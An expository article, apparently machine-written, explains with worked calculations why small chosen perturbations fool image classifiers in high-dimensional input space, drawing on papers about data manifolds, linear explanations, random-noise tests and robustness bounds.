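# Data Clusters in High-Dimensional Space and Why Small Perturbations Defeat Confident Classifiers

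## Clusters, distances and confidence in high-dimensional input space

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount so that a classifier gets it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph. The attacker shifts its colours too slightly for a person to notice, and a neural network that labelled the original "lion" labels the altered copy "library". *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces attacks on classifiers back to 2004, when researchers got e-mails past spam filters by altering the text. The term came into use around 2014, when people were surprised by how small a change could fool image networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that after a decade of work on defences, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

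An image is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. One common explanation for why small perturbations fool confident classifiers is that real images fill only small clusters of this space, and a small step takes an input out of its cluster into a region where the classifier's confidence is meaningless. One problem with this explanation is that it draws on intuition from two-dimensional pictures, and distances and volumes behave differently in three thousand dimensions.

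### An image as a point

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, called a vector. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so its vector has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, which programs usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The vector specifies a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, just as two numbers specify a point in a plane. The number of values in an input is its ambient dimension. All possible images of this size fill a cube with sides of length 1, which contains every possible photograph at that resolution and every pattern of coloured static. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of this size in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane.

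Changing an image moves it from one point in input space to another, and there are several ways to measure the size of that step. The ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value. The mean squared error is the average squared change per value, which equals ε²/n for a step of ℓ2 size ε in n dimensions. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) prefer the mean squared error for comparing images of different resolutions.

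An attack succeeds if the class with the highest probability after the step is wrong and the size of the step does not exceed a fixed limit. For CIFAR-10 the most common limit is an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, which allows each colour value to change by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale used in image files. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attacks within a given limit. Researchers cannot search every possible step, so they run the strongest attacks they know. These may miss steps that would succeed, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

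Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compare three slightly different definitions of an adversarial example that theorists use. Under the first, the perturbation changes the classifier's prediction. Under the second, the prediction is wrong for the new point. Under the third, the prediction differs from the true label of the original. The three definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original and the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows.

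How long is a step of 8/255? Suppose it changes every one of the 3,072 values by the full amount. Its ℓ2 length is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

Turning a single pixel from black to white changes its three color values by 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 length of √3 ≈ 1.73. A faint change spread over the whole image can have the same ℓ2 length because many small differences add up.

A random number between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so the squared difference between two of them averages 1/6. Two random points in the cube, with 3,072 values each, therefore have an average squared distance of 512, the reference figure that Salvatore and colleagues use, and are about √512 ≈ 22.6 apart. An attacker may move a point one thirteenth of that distance.

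The factor of thirteen does not depend on the dimension, since both lengths grow with the square root of the number of values. For a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the lengths are about 12.2 and 158, and the ratio is the same. The comparison also uses random points in the cube, which look like static, so it does not measure how far apart a typical cat and a typical truck lie, or how far a cat is from the nearest point that a network classifies as a truck.

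### The part of the cube that holds the data

Real images make up a tiny, structured part of the 3,072-dimensional cube. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) supports this view with two observations from a textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. Random pixels almost never form a meaningful picture. Each real image also has close neighbours that are real images, which can be reached by gradually changing its brightness or contrast.

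Such observations motivate the manifold hypothesis, which states that high-dimensional data such as images lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. A manifold is a surface, possibly curved, with any number of dimensions. For example, a crumpled sheet of paper sits in a three-dimensional room, but an ant on the sheet can move in only two independent ways, so the ambient dimension is 3 and the intrinsic dimension is 2. The difference between them is the codimension, here 1, which counts the independent directions that lead off the sheet. A straight line between two points on a curved surface leaves the surface, so blending two photographs of faces value by value generally produces an implausible picture, as *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates.

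For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues put the intrinsic dimension somewhere between 13 and 26. With 20 as a round figure, the codimension is 3,052.

*Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* warns that people in machine learning use the word "manifold" loosely. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, describe the manifold hypothesis as still debated and show that the usual estimators of intrinsic dimension underestimate it when it is high. They also discuss a version of the hypothesis with several separate surfaces instead of one. Brown and colleagues (2023) found evidence for that version in common image datasets, where images of one class seem to share a connected region and images of different classes seem to lie on disconnected ones. Serban and colleagues illustrate the idea with handwritten digits. Moving within the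 cluster of sevens tilts or shifts the seven, while moving to another cluster changes the digit.

The data region of a class is the small part of input space that contains nearly all real examples of that class, and it may consist of several clusters. The data manifold is an idealisation of this region as a smooth, low-dimensional surface. A step along the surface is called on-manifold, and a step that leaves it is called off-manifold.

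What does a random step do at a point on such a surface? Close up, a smooth surface is nearly flat, so one can turn the coordinate axes until the first 20 run along the surface and the other 3,052 point away from it. A random direction favours no axis. On average, therefore, each axis receives 1/3,072 of the squared length of the step, and the 20 axes along the surface receive 20/3,072 together. The part of the step that runs along the surface has a length of about

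√(20/3,072) ≈ 0.08,

or 8% of the whole, and the part that leads off it has 99.7%. The angle between the step and the surface is about 85 degrees. Almost every direction leads off the data.

The result hardly depends on the exact intrinsic dimension, so doubts about the estimators do little to weaken it. If the dimension were 500, the component along the surface would rise to 40% of the length, and the component leading off the surface would still be 91%.

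Another idealisation is the Gaussian cluster, a cloud of points around a centre in which each of the d values varies independently around its average, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. When d is large, almost no points lie near the centre, even though the density is highest there. The squared distance from the centre is a sum of d independent terms that average σ² each, so it is about σ²d, and the distance is about σ√d. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves that for σ = 1 the average distance differs from √d by at most 1/√d, and that the variance of the distance is at most 2 in any dimension. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions, 100 random points had an average distance of 100.03 from the centre, with a variance of about 0.5.

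The shell's radius grows with the dimension, but its thickness does not. In 3,072 dimensions, the points lie about 55.4σ from the centre, give or take 0.7σ. Almost none lie near the centre because that region has so little volume. A ball of half the radius has (1/2)^3,072 of the full ball's volume, a fraction with more than 900 zeros after the decimal point, and the higher density near the centre does not make up for this. Two points in the cluster are about σ√(2d) ≈ 78.4σ apart, so each point is closer to the empty centre than to almost any other point in the cluster.

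Such a cluster spreads in every direction, so it has codimension zero, but small random steps also leave it. With σ = 0.1, the shell has a radius of 5.54. A random step of length 1.74 is almost perpendicular to the line from the centre, so by Pythagoras it ends at a radius of √(5.54² + 1.74²) ≈ 5.81. This is 0.27 further out, about four times the shell's typical spread of 0.07.

The thin shell is an instance of concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set of substantial volume. More formally, if a set holds at least half of the probability in a space with strong concentration, the probability that lies further than ε from the set falls exponentially as ε grows. The inner and outer halves of the cluster each hold half of the probability, so almost every point lies close to both halves and therefore in a thin shell around the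 boundary between them. Several theorems about adversarial examples apply the same reasoning to the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

### Logits, confidence and the decision boundary

A network that sorts images into ten classes ends in ten numbers, the logits, one for each class. They can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all,

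p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_k)).

With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 105, 102 and 101 give the same probabilities as 5, 2 and 1. The probabilities also always add up to 1. A network with the classes cat, truck and airplane has no output for "none of these", so even for an image of coloured static it divides all the probability among those three classes. It can express doubt by spreading the probability evenly, but ordinary training rewards only high probability on the correct class at the training examples, and the network's outputs for other inputs are a by-product of that training.

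The decision boundary is the set of points where the most probable class changes. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) describes it as a surface of D − 1 dimensions in a space of D dimensions, just as a border on a flat map is a line. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point on that boundary. The confident region of a class is the set of inputs for which the classifier gives that class a probability above a fixed threshold, which is 0.9 in the work of Salvatore and colleagues.

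### The explanation and its parts

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Khoury and Hadfield-Menell explain that training finds a decision boundary that classifies the low-dimensional data manifold well but misclassifies many points just off it. When the manifold has high codimension, many directions lead off it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists similar ideas from Tanay and Griffin, who analysed linear classifiers in 2016, and from Stutz and colleagues, who in 2019 treated any adversarial examples on the manifold as ordinary generalisation errors.

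The explanation needs four claims to be true:

1. The data regions are small.
2. Small steps leave them.
3. Outside them, the classifier's confidence is unreliable.
4. That unreliability causes adversarial examples.

Each of these claims has its own evidence, and some can be true even if others are false, though people tend to accept or reject them all together.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues make "small" precise with the idea of a localized distribution, which has nearly all of its probability in a set of volume at most C·e^(−an). Here n is the ambient dimension and C and a are constants, so the volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension rises. Some papers call such a distribution "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure. The two have nearly opposite consequences, because the theorems that use concentration of measure to prove that adversarial examples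 are unavoidable need the data to be well spread out. Whether real image classes are localized is an empirical question.

By the arithmetic above, a small random step almost certainly leaves the data manifold. But an attacker chooses a step for its effect on the classifier, and the 8% figure does not rule out a step in one of the 20 directions along the surface. Whether adversarial examples leave the data distribution is disputed. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), Gilmer and colleagues rejected the assumption that they come from a different distribution than legitimate data. Leaving the manifold also need not change the correct label. Camera sensor noise moves a photo of a cat off the manifold, and the photo still shows a cat. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore require a robust classifier to be correct throughout a tube containing all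 points within ε of the manifold. This tube has the full ambient dimension, however few dimensions the manifold has.

Unreliable confidence, for its part, need not mean high confidence everywhere. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, bred images by random mutation and kept whichever ones raised a network's confidence. Within 50 generations a network for handwritten digits assigned 99.99% confidence to patterns that no person would take for digits. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, held out better against images mutated pixel by pixel: after 20,000 generations the median confidence was about 22%, though for 45 classes the search still reached 99%. Both networks are old. The result remains a good illustration of how much larger the confident region of a class can be than its data region. (Salvatore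 and colleagues estimate some 3,060 dimensions for the confident regions of a standard CIFAR-10 network, against 10 to 20 for the images themselves.)

### Two classifiers in the plane

A case with two input values, x and y, shows why the causal claim needs separate support. All examples of class A lie on the x-axis between x = −2.5 and x = −1.5, and all examples of class B lie on it between x = 1.5 and x = 2.5. The data region is two line segments with no area. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, and its codimension is also 1 because y is zero in every example.

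In the first classifier, the logit of B minus the logit of A is 3x. It classifies every example correctly, with at least 98.9% confidence. A confidence of 90% requires the logits to differ by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so the confident region of B is everything to the right of x = 0.73, including the point (2, 9), which resembles nothing in the data. In a square from −10 to 10 on both axes, the two confident regions cover 93% of the area. However, a step shorter than 1.5 can't change the classification of any example, because every example is at least that far from the decision boundary, the vertical line x = 0.

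The second classifier computes 3x + 60y. On the data y is zero, so it gives the same probabilities as the first classifier on every example, and no test on real data could distinguish them. But its boundary now passes just below the segment of class B. From the point (2, 0), a downward step of 0.1 reaches the boundary, and a step of 0.2 reaches a point that the classifier assigns to A with 99.8% confidence.

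In both cases the data region is tiny, almost any step leaves it, and the classifier is confident across nearly the whole square without data to justify it. Only the second classifier has adversarial examples. The two differ in where a confident region of the wrong class sits relative to the data, and the region's size is a poor guide to its position.

Small data regions do not make errors unavoidable either. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that if classes occupy small and well-separated regions, it is reasonable to expect robust classifiers to exist. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell construct the decision boundary of such a classifier as the set of points equally far from the two nearest class manifolds. A classifier with this boundary classifies the whole tube correctly as long as the tube is narrower than the distance from the data to the boundary. In the plane, this boundary is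 the vertical line of the first classifier.

So the explanation also has to cover why training would produce something like the second classifier when the first fits the data equally well. A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to produce one kind of solution among the many that fit. In this example, gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weight on y in proportion to the y-values of the training examples. Those are all zero, so the weight keeps its initial value. The resulting classifier is robust if that value is 0 but not if it is 60. An image classifier whose data had an intrinsic dimension of 20 would have 3,052 directions like y at every point, and a network's many layers make its behaviour along them far harder to work out.

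## Calculations and tests comparing random steps with chosen steps

Almost any step from an image leads off the data manifold, yet networks usually classify the result correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured this on MNIST, a collection of 28×28 grey-scale images of handwritten digits. For each test image they searched for the smallest change that made a small network misclassify it, so the error rate on the altered images was 100% by construction. These changes averaged about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 size of about 1.7. Gaussian noise of the same size gave three such networks error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, compared with about 2% on clean images. Even with noise so strong that a person can hardly read the digits, accuracy was 51%.

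*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) points out that a randomly perturbed input, like an adversarial example, generally lies outside the support of the data distribution (the set where real examples can occur). Leaving that set therefore can't be enough to cause an error.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling around an image rarely hits. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on a line but are almost never drawn at random. They offered this only as a possible explanation, and another of their results is hard to reconcile with it. Images altered to fool one network also fooled a second network, which had different layers but was trained on the same digits, 26% of the time. The figure rose to 98% when they lengthened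 the steps to 0.1 per pixel. If errors were scattered in tiny pockets, it is hard to see why two networks would have them in the same places.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that pockets are not needed to explain adversarial examples. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, sums the results and picks a class according to whether the total is above or below a threshold. If w is the list of weights, a step η changes the total by w·η, the sum of each weight times the change in the corresponding input value. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε moves the total most by changing every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n weights of average magnitude m, the total then moves by εmn. The ℓ∞ size of the step remains ε as n increases,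 but its effect on the total grows in proportion to n.

Suppose that all 3,072 weights for a CIFAR-10 image have magnitude 0.01 and that ε is 8/255. The chosen step moves the total by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96. If the attacker picks the direction of each change by tossing a coin, most contributions cancel, and the total typically moves by only 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017. The chosen step typically moves the total √3,072 ≈ 55 times as far as the random one.

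The factor is the same for steps of equal ℓ2 length. The shortest path to a flat decision boundary follows a single direction, that of the weights. A random step in d dimensions typically has only 1/√d of its length along that direction, or 1.8% for CIFAR-10, by the same calculation that gave 8% for the 20 directions along the data manifold. Random steps therefore rarely reach the boundary, even though they leave the data along the thousands of directions that lead off it.

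Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Chosen steps with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. Such steps are visible, but people can still read the digits easily. For neural networks, they replaced the weights with the gradient, the rate at which the training loss changes with each input value. This attack, the fast gradient sign method, treats the network as linear near the image. It made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

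They also tracked the network's output along the attack direction. Beyond a certain step length, the wrong answers occurred in long unbroken stretches rather than in isolated pockets. On this account, networks trained for the same task also learn similar weights, so a direction that fools one tends to fool others.

The factor of √d compares two steps but does not determine how far away the boundary is. A linear classifier in 3,072 dimensions may have a wide or narrow margin. Partly for this reason, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) attributes adversarial examples to boundaries that lean towards the data, like the boundary of the second classifier in the plane.

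Networks also have curved boundaries, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the random step needed to change a prediction is still about √d times the margin if the boundary is flat enough. Their condition is strict: at every point on the boundary, the largest ball that touches it there without crossing it must have a radius of at least 5d times the margin, which is over 15,000 times the margin for CIFAR-10. Even so, they found that the formula matched measurements on the leading networks of the time.

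Their theorem also covers an attacker who can choose the best step within a set of m directions selected at random from all d. The shortest successful step is then about √(d/m) times the margin, which is only ten times the margin with 1% of the directions. For 20 directions out of 3,072 the factor is about 12, and for the other 3,052 it is about 1.003. If the 20 directions along the data manifold had no special relation to the classifier, the shortest successful step would therefore lead almost entirely off the manifold. But training makes a classifier respond to differences between real images, so these 20 directions are not a random selection, and the factor of 12 is only a baseline.

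### Why random tests miss nearby errors

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, worked out how rarely random steps succeed. Take an input at distance ε from a flat boundary, and draw random steps evenly from a ball of radius δ around it. The probability that such a step crosses the boundary is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

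where n is the ambient dimension. For n = 3,072 and a ball with twice the radius of the shortest successful step, this is less than 10^(−192). With ten times the radius it is about one in ten million. A tester who tries a few thousand random steps would conclude that the classifier is stable.

This concerns a single input. To show that the situation can be typical, they modelled two classes as balls of radius 1 with centres 2ε apart and data spread fairly evenly within each ball. The classifier's boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. If ε is 0.1, the balls overlap almost completely in a two-dimensional drawing, and the classifier seems unable to tell the classes apart. But in 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies within a few hundredths of any flat slice through its centre, so nearly every point is about 0.1 from the boundary, on the correct side.

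For evenly spread data, their theorems give these results:

- The classifier is wrong on at most about one point in ten million.
- For all but about one point in ten million, some step of length 0.2 changes the prediction.
- A random step from a ball of radius 0.2 causes an error with a probability of at most about 1 in 45,000.

Similar results have been proved for other data distributions and for gently warped boundaries. In this model, the gradient also points straight at the boundary, so an attacker can easily find the small perturbations that random tests miss.

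The gap between random and chosen steps depends on a margin between the data and the boundary. In a variant of the model where the classes are two half-balls whose flat faces touch at the boundary, typical points lie only about 1/√n from it. A random step of fixed length moves a point towards or away from the boundary by a distance also proportional to 1/√n, so its probability of causing an error does not vanish as the dimension grows. A margin that is small but much larger than 1/√n makes the classifier look stable in random tests while leaving it vulnerable to chosen steps.

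Sutton and colleagues then tested networks they had trained to tell pairs of classes apart on three datasets, and two existing networks for ImageNet, ResNet50 and VGG19. They moved each correctly classified image along the gradient until the prediction changed. If this worked, they tried 2,000 random steps on the same image, drawn from balls with 2, 5 and 10 times the radius of the successful attack. The table gives results for test images, with medians over several pairs of classes for the first three datasets. The last three columns show the share of attackable images for which at least one of the 2,000 random steps changed the prediction.

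| Data | Attackable images | Random, 2× | Random, 5× | Random, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.4% |

A chosen step of length 1.94 was enough to make the network misclassify one photograph of a cat. Random steps ten times as long covered the picture in heavy static, but only 83 of 2,000 caused a misclassification. For a photograph of an aeroplane, only 4 did. The ImageNet images have 150,528 values each, and their lower figures fit the prediction that random steps become less effective as the dimension grows.

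The figures for ten times the attack size are still much higher than the formula predicts. With a chance of one in ten million per step, 2,000 random steps should find an error for at most about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but they found one for two images in five. This may be partly because the attack tried only one direction per image, so its length is an upper limit on the margin. If a flat boundary lay at 0.6 of that length, 2,000 random steps would succeed for about half of the images. Curved boundaries could also contribute. The experiment confirms that chosen steps are far more effective than random ones, but is too coarse to confirm the exact factor.

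### Error rates under noise and the nearest error

Random steps do occasionally cause errors, and their success rate can be used to estimate the margin. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start again from a flat boundary. If each input value receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the movement towards the boundary also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. A share μ of noisy copies ends up on the wrong side, and the distance to the nearest error is

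−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share μ of the probability below it. For an error rate of 1% this point is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away. The noisy copies themselves lie about 5.54 from a CIFAR-10 image, 24 times as far. This classifier is right about 99% of the points that noise reaches off the data, and it still has an adversarial example close by.

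Ford and colleagues compared this formula with several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and searched for the nearest error with a repeated gradient attack. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so the noise errors for one class can give a poor estimate of the overall margin.

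One exception was an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, which became more robust to small chosen steps but no better at handling noise. Its boundary is too far from flat for the formula to apply. A theorem on concentration of measure limits the typical distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error, whatever the shape of the boundary, but it does not limit the distance from the clean image.

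The formula may also explain why training on noisy images is a weak defence. For the nearest error to be 0.5 away, a classifier with a flat boundary would need an error rate below about one in 3.5 million at σ = 0.1. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ up to 0.15, it reached only 77.5% accuracy on noisy test images. They did find that noise training moderately improved robustness.

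Other studies found that training on random noise helped less. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on random changes of ±ε to every pixel, and their attack still fooled it 86.2% of the time, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on chosen steps. With the strongest noise that Sutton and colleagues added to every pixel, accuracy fell by 5 to 21 percentage points across nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and for seven of the pairs more than 90% of the correctly classified test images were still vulnerable to attack. Their test allowed steps of up to length 5, so it could easily have missed improved resistance to smaller steps.

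### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

The model of two overlapping balls has a weakness as an explanation of adversarial examples. Its boundary is the best possible, and a chosen step of length 0.2 moves a typical point out of its own ball and into the other, so the new prediction is correct. In an adversarial image, the prediction changes even though the picture still shows the same thing.

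Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study attacks without this weakness. They assume that the true label depends on a weighted sum of the input values, with true weights w*, and that a classifier has learned somewhat different weights ŵ. An attack is "consistent" if it changes the classifier's prediction but leaves the true sum as it was. The step must then be perpendicular to w*, and only the part of ŵ that is also perpendicular to w* can respond to it. If that part has length L, a consistent attack of ℓ2 size ε exists exactly when

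εL ≥ |ŵ·x|.

For the second classifier in the plane, for example, the true label depends only on x, but the learned weights are 3 and 60, so L is 60. At the point (2, 0) the learned sum is 6, so a step of 6/60 = 0.1 is enough, as before.

When the data is a Gaussian cluster with typical length 1, the probability that an input has a consistent attack is 2Φ(ε√(d(1 − m²))) − 1. Here Φ is the share of the standard bell curve below a given point, ε is the length of the step, d is the number of dimensions, and m is the cosine of the angle between the true and learned weights. If m is 0.99 (an angle of about 8 degrees) and ε is 0.05, 30% of inputs have a consistent attack in 3,072 dimensions, and 99% do in 150,528 dimensions. A small error in the learned weights is enough because the attacker can put the whole step in the direction of that error.

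More training data brings ŵ closer to w*, but Vilucchio and colleagues show that when weights can take any value, even the best possible estimate from a limited sample is slightly off. In one of their calculations, a consistent attack of size about 1/√d flips half of the labels. This size is also the standard deviation of each input value in this cluster, so the attack moves the input one standard deviation along a single direction, well within the data's ordinary variation. In this model, a classifier can therefore have adversarial examples inside the data region.

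## Theorems about every possible classifier

The calculations so far assumed a flat or nearly flat decision boundary. Several theorems drop that assumption and limit the robustness of every possible classifier. The limit depends on the distribution of the data. If the data is spread out widely enough, nearly every input has an adversarial example.

### Distances to half of a cube

Imagine a classifier that sorts 32×32 colour images into "dark" and "bright" according to whether their 3,072 values average less or more than ½. Its boundary is a flat surface through the centre of the cube, and the distance from an image to this surface is

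|(x₁ − ½) + … + (x_n − ½)| / √n.

For random images, each term in the sum has variance 1/12, so the sum has a typical size of √(n/12). Dividing by √n gives the typical distance to the boundary between dark and bright, which is √(1/12) ≈ 0.29 in any dimension. Two random images are about 22.6 apart, yet 96% of random images lie within 0.6 of that boundary.

A cleverer division of the cube would not help much. Among all sets that hold half the probability of a Gaussian cluster with standard deviation 1, the set on one side of a flat surface through the centre has the fewest points near it. At least a share Φ(r) of the cluster therefore lies within r of any such set, where Φ(r) is again the share of the standard bell curve below r. Replacing each coordinate of each point with the share of the bell curve below that coordinate spreads the cluster evenly over the cube. The bell curve is nowhere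 higher than 1/√(2π), so this replacement shrinks every distance to at most 1/√(2π), about 0.4, of its former length. Therefore, if a set fills at least half of the cube, at least a share Φ(√(2π)·ε) of the cube lies within ε of it.

If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to the class "cat", the rest of the cube is a set of this kind. For ε = 1.74, the ℓ2 length of a full step of 8/255, the share of the cube farther than ε from that set is at most 1 − Φ(4.36), or about 6.5 millionths. So almost none of the cube is both inside the cat region and more than 1.74 from its edge, whatever the region's shape. The same is true of every other class except perhaps one, since only one class can fill more than half of the cube.

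### The two-spheres experiment

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested whether trained networks run into a limit of this kind. The data lies on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and a network has to tell which sphere a point is on. Most of the experiments use 500 dimensions, so each sphere is a data manifold of 499 dimensions with codimension 1. Almost all directions therefore run along the data, whereas for images almost all directions lead off it.

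A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors in a test on 20 million more. An adversarial attack on this network rescaled the point to its original length after each gradient step, so the point never left the sphere and every adversarial example was a valid member of its original class. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

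Adversarial examples therefore don't have to lie off the data manifold. Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that explains the result. If a classifier is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

The proof uses a 1977 theorem that among all error sets covering a given share of a sphere, the one farthest from the other points on average is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. Each coordinate of a random point on a high-dimensional sphere follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. A cap that covers a share μ begins only Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n from the equator.

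In 500 dimensions, the limit on the average distance to the nearest error is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and 0.23 for one error in ten million. An average distance of 0.5 would require an error rate below 10^(−28). The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and found that each one's average distance was close to the limit for its error rate. On this dataset, a network can therefore be made much more robust only by lowering its error rate.

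A classifier without any errors exists. One of the three designs squares weighted sums of its inputs, which makes its boundary an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients. It classifies perfectly if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited data, training found such a solution. With a million examples, most coefficients fell outside this range, though the estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. The errors from coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out for a random point, but an attacker can move the point along the axes where they don't.

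Whether 0.18 is a short distance depends on the comparison, since even the best boundary, a sphere of radius 1.15, is only 0.15 from every data point. The surprise is that nearly every point has an error nearby, even though 20 million random tests found none.

The limit does not carry over to the handwritten digits of MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error set by cutting off the digits at one end of the direction in which they vary most. The set contained 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3, so the data does not rule out a far more robust classifier with the same error rate. A second set, cut off along a direction in which the digits hardly vary, contained only 0.01% of the digits, yet the average distance to it was just 0.084. The orientation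 of the error set makes a large difference because digits, unlike points on a sphere, vary much more in some directions than in others.

### Classes spread over the cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument about the cube to classes that are not spread evenly. Let U be the peak density of a class, with U = 1 for an even spread over the whole cube. Draw a random example from a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The probability that the classifier gets it wrong, or that some step of ℓ2 size at most ε makes it do so, is at least

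1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The fraction without U is a slight overestimate of the share of the cube that is out of reach, 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε). A class with peak density U can have at most U times that share of its examples there. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct.)

For ε = 1.74, exp(−πε²)/(2πε) is about 0.0000068, so with U = 1, at least 99.999% of examples are vulnerable or already misclassified. A class with U = 1 covers the whole cube and overlaps with every other class. If ten classes divide the cube evenly without overlapping, each has U = 10, and the figure is still at least 99.99%, even for a perfect classifier.

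Suppose a class is spread evenly over a slightly smaller cube with sides of 0.99. Its density is 0.99^(−3,072) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹³, which makes the bound negative for a step of 1.74, so it guarantees nothing. The bound rises above zero only for steps longer than about 3, or about 10 if the sides are 0.9.

A class can still be vulnerable when the bound fails. If all the classes share the cube with sides of 0.9, we can stretch that cube to full size and apply the theorem again. A step of 1.74 then counts as 1.93, and nearly every example is vulnerable. Robustness depends on where a class lies relative to the others, but U only compares the class with the whole cube.

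If the classes divide the cube evenly, the true border between them passes close to nearly every point, so the new prediction may also be correct, as in the model of two overlapping balls. Human vision is a classifier too, so the theorem would apply to people if photographs were spread out like the points in the cube, but people are quite robust to small changes in photographs. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, take this robustness as a reason to doubt that such theorems describe natural images.

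The guarantee also depends on how one measures the step. Suppose two classes divide the cube at the value ½ of a single pixel's red level. An ℓ∞ step of 8/255 can change the class of only about 6% of points, while an ℓ2 step of 1.74 can change the class of every point. If an attacker may change only k values, but by any amount, the bound is 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n). With U = 10, changing 200 of the 3,072 values is enough for 99.99% of examples.

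Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the argument in 2026 to attackers who want the classifier to choose one particular wrong class. If the classifier assigns a thousandth of the cube to that class, the cube inequality gives an extra step length of 3.09/√(2π) ≈ 1.23. This length does not grow with the dimension, so it matters less for larger images if the target class's share of the cube doesn't shrink too fast.

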